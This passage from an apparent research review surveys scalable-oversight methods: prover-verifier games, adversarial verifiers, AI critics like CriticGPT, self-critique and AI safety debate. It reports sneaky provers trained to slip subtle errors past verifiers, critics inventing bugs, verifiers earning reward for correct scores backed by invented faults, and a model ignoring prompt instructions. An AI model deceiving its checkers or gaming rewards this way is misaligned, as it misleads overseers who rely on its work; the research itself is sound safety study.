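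Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on GSM8K, once with reinforcement learning and once with imitation, and had other models guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For a Llama and a Gemma model, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for a Qwen model there was almost no difference. Qwen had less to learn, since about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. They conclude that the drift comes from having to discover new ways of reasoning. Three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, tested on one dataset, are weak evidence about the largest models, but the result fits what happened to OpenAI's prover.

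### A verifier that is harder to fool

In OpenAI's game, the sneaky prover needed more training each round before it found wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This might have been only because it shared weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers trained separate attackers against the frozen verifiers, using three different rewards: the one in the table, the −2 version, and the verifier's score alone. The attackers generally took longer to break verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of them broke a version from after the first round within the limit of 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still break verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

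Kirchner and colleagues tried only three attacks, though, with a limited training budget, and they say their tests are far from complete. They did not try the established methods that search directly for text a particular network misjudges.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the sneaky prover's task to single steps. A generator rewrites one step of a correct solution. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier trains on an equal mix of correct steps and errors from current and past generators. Other models scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher on mathematics problems when this verifier guided them step by step than when the strongest competing verifier did. A fixed rule labels the steps by comparing wording, numbers and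 the order of operations with a reference solution, so a generator might learn to exploit mistakes in that rule. The method does not make solutions easier for people to read.

### What the sneaky prover learned

The early deceptions were crude. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the question is how many are left. A sneaky solution from the start of round 1 contained nonsensical speculation about whether relatives had pressured Alex into selling lemonade, but the verifier gave it a high score.

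By the third round, the errors were much smaller. In one problem, Tom and Jerry are painting 1,150 square feet and splitting the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution added up the areas correctly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. Every other step follows, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the division error.

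The researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still received a very low rating. This pattern is consistent with solutions that are sound except in one place.

The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell from round to round, but they may have been getting tired or careless. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and used random assignment in the main study, but that study did not include sneaky solutions.

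### What the helpful prover learned

The evidence for the helpful prover is stronger and comes from the main study. Over the rounds, its accuracy rose, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so their accuracy can't have improved just because the prover persuaded them to approve more.

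OpenAI shows how the solutions changed with a problem about the age of Shawna's father. The starting model calculated Shawna's age as 3² = 9. This gives the right number only because Shawna is 3 times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and the reader has to work out where the square came from. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover gave Aliya's age, multiplied it by 3 to get Shawna's, and multiplied that by 5 to get her father's, restating the relevant fact from the question each time.

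The researchers also ran a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The verifiers again became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, but if it holds up, a robust verifier is not enough to make solutions legible to people.

### How weak should the verifier be?

Training worked much the same for verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute, but it failed with the smallest and largest verifiers.

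Training was unstable when the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute. The provers were weak and their solutions degenerate. One prover answered Shawna's problem with many sentences about introducing "useful notations", turned the ages into dollars and gave 385 as the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions at all. If its scores don't track correctness, the prover can only learn to use whatever phrases score well.

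When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from one round to the next. The researchers think this happened because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The solutions may have been hard to read simply because a strong reader doesn't need every step written out.

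Poor settings could also have caused either failure, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute and reused it for the other sizes. The range of verifier sizes that work may therefore be wider than they found, and it may shift for harder problems. This matters if the small model stands in for a person, because nobody knows which verifier size corresponds to a human reader.

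### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, while the prover trained only for right answers reached about 80%. The lost accuracy is the legibility tax. OpenAI says its method kept half of the improvement from training for right answers alone, which would put the starting model at roughly 40%.

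Part of the legibility tax probably arises because the prover works out its answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Trying three approaches or using a private shorthand might help the prover solve a hard problem, but would lower its score from the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues say that their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic for this reason. They could also have stopped training the comparison prover earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

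Sullivan and Koller argue that keeping a model's reasoning readable must reduce its accuracy to some degree. They prove that any limit on how far a model may drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach. But their measure of drift compares the model's reasoning and answers with everything people would write, including their wrong answers. A model that wrote perfectly clear English and never made a mistake would have drifted infinitely far by this measure. They acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that it still counts, because if people would follow some reasoning with a wrong answer and the model follows it with a right one, the reasoning has changed its meaning. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning must be less accurate. It also doesn't estimate how large the loss would be, and they haven't tested it in an experiment.

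Existing models show a moderate trade-off between accuracy and how much their reasoning helps weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and tested whether much weaker models could reach the right answer when given partial versions. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both. Helping a weak model is not the same as being easy to check, but Roytburg and colleagues found that helpfulness gave some indication of how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic.

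### Solving first and explaining afterwards

If the legibility tax comes from solving and explaining in the same text, one remedy is to separate the two tasks. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this as future work, and Kim and Lee implemented it. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a weak verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer especially convincing. In its sneaky role, it is told the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

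This also changes the definition of completeness. OpenAI's version requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee find that unnatural, because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs for those it solves. They require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is right. They prove that verifier-first equilibria of their game correspond exactly to faithful translators whose solutions the verifier can check.

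They tested the game on grade-school mathematics, with Llama-2-7b as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This result is less impressive because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates how much accuracy the ordinary game loses, because Kim and Lee stopped that game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, and changed several details of OpenAI's method. They add that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main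 cause of its low accuracy.

Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check, so that question remains open. They report that the translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their samples shows how shortening can go wrong. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then wrote "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. Neither translation includes the addition, which would let a reader see which answer is right.

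Kirchner and colleagues see another advantage in separating the two jobs. Training a model's own reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions, and using a translator doesn't change that reasoning. The drawback is that people reading the translation learn little about how the solver reached its answer, and the solver's own reasoning may be unreadable.

### Other rewards for readable work

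Training can also reward readable work without a sneaky prover. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and have a smaller, frozen model finish it. The first model earns one reward if the smaller model reaches the right answer and another if its own answer is right. This didn't lower the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of competition problems, which was 77.0%, against 76.2% with a reward for right answers alone. But the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 45.0%, against 50.0%.

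The smaller model in this method never has to reject anything. Its success shows that it could build on the reasoning, but it might still miss a convincing error. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether people found the reasoning easier to check.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of human work instead. One model repairs faulty programs while another, the discriminator, learns to tell its repairs from those of human programmers. The repair model's reward is zero if the repaired program fails its tests, and otherwise is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the repair. This training raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping the changes about as small as human ones. A model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions in its prompt not to.

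A small change is probably easier to review than a complete rewrite. Damani and colleagues measured the size of the changes, but they didn't test whether reviewers caught more errors. The method also needs human examples, which are scarce for work that people can't yet do.

### Training without an answer key

All of these methods need a way to tell right solutions from wrong ones during training. OpenAI's game uses known answers both to label the verifier's examples and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues hope a model that learns to write legibly on problems with known answers will also write legibly on problems without them, but they trained on a single dataset of easy problems and did not test this.

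Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a model to write olympiad-style proofs, which have no final number to check against an answer key. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, and the predicted score became the reward for the proof-writing model. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs.

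In the last two rounds, automatic scores replaced the human ones. The verifier examined each proof many times, and further model runs checked whether the problems it reported were real. A proof received the lowest score that had enough confirmed reports. If no run found a real problem, the proof counted as correct. The final model, using a large amount of computation at test time, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

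Unlike OpenAI's game, this method uses a verifier that is no weaker than the prover, since the prover starts each round from the verifier's weights. It also doesn't train any model to write deceptive proofs. The result doesn't show that a weak reader could check the proofs, or that the verifier would still judge proofs correctly if a prover were trying to fool it. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but if every run misses the same flaw, the flawed proof is labelled correct and added to the verifier's training data.

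## What does a critic add to a single answer?

A prover can learn to write for a weak judge, and a critic can also help the judge check an answer without changing it. In the simplest protocol, the critic reports a fault, and the judge checks that report instead of searching the whole solution before giving a verdict.

A critique gives the judge better grounds for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. If the judge confirms a serious error, that is enough to reject the answer, however good the rest is. If the critic's objection turns out to be false, the answer may still have a different flaw. When the critic reports no errors, that is reassuring only if it rarely misses them.

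### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human ones, which they could adopt or edit. One critique in the paper was that a summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it is in a video game.

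People found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries with help and 54% without. To check whether people were just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also had writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw in some summaries and record what it was. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the complaints valid with help and 73% without, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task took people ten minutes at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people cannot check at all.

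### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state every flaw it recognises. Their model could give a yes-or-no judgement on whether a summary had a flaw, and could also write a critique. They chose the better summary from each pair in two ways, once using the model's yes-or-no score and once using people's judgement of how serious a flaw its critiques had exposed. If the model could put everything it recognised into words, the critiques should have worked as well as the score, but they worked less well, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The score also did better on a logic task, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

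One worrying explanation is that the model detects faults that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues suggest a less worrying one, that the score relies on clues such as writing style. A model might recognise the style of a careless writer and correctly predict that the summary is flawed, but be unable to identify a specific flaw for a judge to check.

### Bugs planted in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF, which requires people to rank critiques, and this is hard for people who don't know what is wrong with the code. So contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code and wrote an explanation of it before ranking critiques of the altered code. To make the bugs subtler, the contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each one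 in at least one of three attempts. In a prover-verifier game, a sneaky prover can supply flawed solutions without this human work.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review the same code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they did not know some of the libraries.

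Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. A person had already noticed the natural bugs in this test, so neither figure shows how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

A critic can point out real bugs, but it can also raise trivial complaints and invent bugs. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass. It also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which was trivial because nobody had asked for a program that writes files. Model critiques contained many more trivial complaints and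 invented bugs than human critiques did, and CriticGPT critiques edited by contractors contained an intermediate number. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about bugs that did not exist.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second raters who saw its critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters working without critiques. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critique may have swayed some raters toward a lower mark. The result still suggests that a critic is useful for deciding which answers need a second look.

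The critic did not significantly help contractors on hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a program that passed its tests and one that failed, and they could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many programs to find each pair but gave the contractors only one critique of each program.

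They also trained models to judge whether code contained a planted bug, without saying where. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a model asked for a specific error can sometimes find one that a yes-or-no judgement misses, which is the opposite of what happened with the summaries.

### More errors found, more false alarms

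A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real error, but also more likely to include false complaints. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. How much this tradeoff matters depends on the judge, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A cautious critic reports an error in 12 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. An eager critic reports an error in 18 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. The judge accepts every answer in which the critic reports no error, and recognises every real error the critic points out.

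| Invented count over 100 answers | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are true | 12 of 16 (75%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Wrong answers among those with no report | 8 of 84 (10%) | 2 of 58 (3%) |
| Wrong verdicts if the judge believes every report | 12 | 26 |
| Wrong verdicts if the judge believes a quarter of false reports | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts if the judge believes no false report | 8 | 2 |

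The eager critic is better only for a judge who believes fewer than 30% of false reports. A weak judge may believe more than that, and so be safer with a critic that finds fewer errors, even though weak judges most need help finding them.

Checking reports also takes time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor to CriticGPT that reviews proposed changes to software. They want it to make a comment only when this quantity is large:

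P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a true report saves an hour, checking any report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Assuming the eager critic's reports include all of the cautious critic's, it adds 26 more, of which 6 are true. Each extra report saves about 14 minutes on average and takes about 25 to deal with, so a programmer would be better off without them. If a missed bug could set the programmer back a week, the same reports would be worth reading.

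OpenAI tuned this reviewer to raise few false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues say that a critic used to train a code-writing model should instead catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. No person has to read its reports, and it may have information about the task that a reviewer of finished code lacks. But false alarms that follow a pattern can harm training too, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may become overly cautious or adopt an artificial style.

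A better critic can catch more critical bugs while raising fewer false alarms, as the reviewer did when it could read the whole codebase and run programs instead of seeing only the proposed change.

### Checking the critic

A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues noticed this while training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, which lists the faults in a proof before scoring it and so acts as both critic and judge. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score for the proof and s was the expert's. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earned the full reward for saying 0, even if the fault it described did not exist.

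They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's reports. Mathematicians rated a sample of reports on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The verifier's old reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported only by invented faults could get a reward of zero. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so ratings from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

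Shao and colleagues assume, as the basic protocol does, that confirming a stated fault is easier than finding one. They add that models need fewer examples to learn to confirm faults. Checking the second model may therefore not require an endless series of models, each checking the one before.

Later work differs mainly in what it checks a critic against. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses experts' annotations of proofs. A model compares each critique with the annotations to see whether the critic found the first fatal error and whether it invented any errors. Objections to steps after the first fatal error do not count as invented. The same comparison can be used to reward critics in training, but experts have to annotate the proofs first.

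*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests whether a critic has flagged a real error without needing an expert to locate it. For each of 800 wrong answers, a model tried to solve the problem four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. If the step is a real error, the attempts that start after it should succeed less often. The test is indirect, since a correct step can still fail to help solve the problem, and a model that continues from a wrong step may correct the mistake.

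In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger one. The researchers keep a critique for training only if the stronger model gives the correct answer after reading it, a test that requires a known answer. The critique must also pass a check for relevance, because the stronger model might have corrected itself after any vague prompt to look again.

Preparing a proof for checking can also cause false alarms. The system in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof in blocks and checks each one. A separate model then checks the reported errors against the original proof to decide which are genuine and which the rewriting introduced. It also has instructions to ignore harmless brevity, which often causes trivial complaints.

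### Right answers by the wrong method

Checking the steps of a solution is useful because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. But a solution can fail even if every step is correct. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. The result could be a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a checker that compares each line only with the one before it would miss the error. *QED* also found that a single checker told to look at everything, from the problem statement to the citations, tended to miss critical faults.

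*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating when the problem calls for a derivation. A standard puzzle, which is not from the paper, shows how checking each step can miss this. Straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and the solver has to find the largest number of regions they can divide the circle into. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A solver that notices the doubling and answers 16 for five points is right, and its four earlier counts are also correct. For six points the same method gives 32, but the true number is 31. The solver never showed why the number should double, and a critic that looks for false statements may not notice the missing argument.

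Across eleven models, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from such shortcuts. The share of all solutions that used one rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline a problem, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

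These figures come from a panel of models that makes the usual critics' mistakes. Compared with expert labels on a sample of solutions, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. That follows only where shortcuts are common, because at those error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts in any set where fewer than about 30% of solutions used one. The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions, but the figures for the strongest models could be too high.

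An answer reached by a shortcut can still be proven right. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. A judge can therefore accept it, but learns less about whether the model will solve the next problem.

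### Can a model criticise its own answer?

The critic can be the same model that wrote the answer. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise.

Results on reasoning problems were less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues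 did the same, accuracy rose, because the model could no longer change a right answer to a wrong one.

This is the false alarm problem again. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If a review changed 5% of the right answers, it would lose more right answers than it could gain by correcting all 9 wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct, and that asking them to review it may have pushed them towards a different answer.

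Training aimed at self-assessment has since made models much better at it. DeepSeekMath-V2's prover had the same weakness at first. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then trained it with a reward that gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The self-assessment was graded on how closely the prover's score for its own proof matched the verifier's, and on whether the faults it reported were real.

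A prover that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect therefore receives a reward of 0, while one that accurately describes the proof's faults receives 0.24. A correct proof that the prover recognises as correct receives 1, so success is always rewarded more than admitting failure. After this training, the prover could use its own criticism to revise its proofs. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts, up to eight. The verifier scored the proofs in that test, but mathematicians examined the prover's work on the hardest problems and found that the prover usually identified the real faults in the proofs it had failed to complete.

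*ReCrit* (2026) addresses Huang and colleagues' finding more directly. It rewards a model when its second pass corrects a wrong answer and penalizes it when the second pass makes a right answer wrong. On three sets of science questions, the second pass corrected more answers than it made wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a code reviewer that uses the same underlying model as the code writer, so it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on model-written code and 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't count bugs that the model introduces when writing and then misses when reviewing.

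## Why should an opponent help a judge who is weaker than both sides?

A critic can invent an error, and a weak judge may believe it. One remedy is to let the other side attack the objection, then let the critic attack that reply, and so on until the disputed point is simple enough for the judge to settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game for training AI systems.

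### The rules of the game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge may be told to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

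The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Programs had already mastered Go this way, and Irving and colleagues use the game to explain why a weak judge might be enough. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can make the best reply, and the two copies can play on until the game ends, when the beginner only has to count the score.

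The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A three-person game they designed shows why the claim might hold. Two players see a photograph of a cat that is hidden from the judge, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The other player, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be green above or below the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the facts around it, so the liar eventually runs out of explanations. Staff at OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, played the game informally,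 and the honest player tended to win. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the paper, adds that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because it is hard to make up a detailed lie quickly.

### What one reply can expose

The paper's main example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

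The judge might have felt sure after hearing "Bali", and sure of the opposite after hearing about the passport. So the debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

If the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one. The opponent can beat any answer except the best by naming a better destination, so the first debater can win only by naming the best one. Because the opponent does the searching, the judge has to compare only two places instead of all of them.

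A debate like this follows a single line of argument, so it leaves out most of what a travel guide would include. A debater that abandons its position loses. If the first debater had answered the Bali suggestion with "Wait, no, Hawaii", the second should win, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The debate penalizes a change of mind that would be sensible in ordinary conversation, because the training is supposed to produce debaters that open with their best answer.

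### Halving a dispute

A debate can also settle a question that is too large for the judge to examine. Suppose a ledger contains 1,024 payments and a debater says that they add up to $512,000, when the true total is $511,300. If the opponent disputes the total, the debater must give a total for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to $512,000. Since $512,000 is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to a half whose total is wrong. The debater then splits that half, and the process repeats.

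| Halvings so far | Payments in dispute | Debater's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | $512,000 | $511,300 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | $257,600 | $256,900 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | $128,900 | $128,200 |
| 9 | 837 and 838 | $1,640 | $940 |
| 10 | 837 | $1,150 | $450 |

After ten halvings, the debater has to claim that payment 837 was $1,150. The judge looks it up, finds $450 and rules for the opponent. The judge has done ten additions and read one entry, and a ledger twice as long would take only one more step. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The debaters halve the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

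The opponent needs to know the true total for each half. If it only suspected an error somewhere, it would have to guess which half contained it at each step, and ten guesses would lead to the one false entry with probability 1/1,024, the same as picking a payment at random. When the original total is true, the first debater is the honest side and needs the same knowledge to give true subtotals at every step. Any path the opponent chooses then ends at an entry that matches the ledger.

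The judge has to add correctly, hold the debater to the totals it has already stated, and accept that one false entry refutes the whole sum. The ledger also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden.

Evidence often doesn't divide as neatly as a sum. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. An opponent that doesn't know which entries are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing a false one. If the debater instead says that exactly 50 papers qualify, a single false entry could reverse the conclusion,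 and a random pick would find it only one time in 50. Under the paper's protocol, the opponent can win by showing that a claim depends this heavily on single pieces of evidence.

### From NP to PSPACE

Complexity theory can describe how much an opponent adds. It models the judge as a program limited to the class P, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as roughly the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of time.

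A judge who reads a single unopposed argument can settle problems in NP, where true claims have short proofs, such as a factor of RSA-260. It is harder to prove that Black can force a win from some position in Go. A list of winning moves proves little, because White might have replied differently. If White has 20 plausible replies at each of ten turns, a full proof must cover about ten trillion lines of play. If an opponent plays White and chooses the strongest reply each time, the judge needs to see only one game.

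In logical notation, an unopposed argument x can settle a question q of the form

there is an x such that the judge accepts (q, x).

Adding a reply y allows questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (q, x, y).

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it also contains much harder problems.

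Debate can reach PSPACE because the debaters can repeatedly halve the part of a computation they disagree about. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible memory states, so a computation that never repeats a state takes fewer than 2^m steps. One debater states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They then do the same with that half, and after about m halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 100 bits, the computation could take about 10^30 steps, but the dispute would take about 100 halvings. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by running through all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory for each.

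The method fails for processes that involve chance. In a simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater can choose the outcome of each step so that every step looks plausible but the combined result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

The mathematics is older than the proposal. Li and colleagues trace parts of it to 1981 work by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines, and to a 1997 model by Feige and Kilian in which provers compete before a judge.

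Interactive proofs with one prover can also handle every problem in PSPACE, so an opponent isn't strictly necessary. But the known general method rewrites the problem as polynomial equations, which the verifier tests at random values. Nobody knows how to write equations that capture a person's judgement of whether a paragraph is accurate. Debate avoids this because the judge only has to answer the last small question, by whatever means they have.

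Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### How much the judge has to read

A debate that fits in PSPACE could still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

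The main result is that for an input of n bits, the judge needs to read only a constant multiple of log n bits for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. These problems are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length, and problems outside it require the judge to read more bits.

The proof uses cross-examination. One debater writes out a whole computation as the outputs of m simple logic gates. If any output is wrong, the opponent names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for its stated output and two inputs. The total is 13 bits for 1,024 gates and 43 bits for a trillion. For problems too hard to compute directly, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then apply cross-examination to the calculation that decides who won it.

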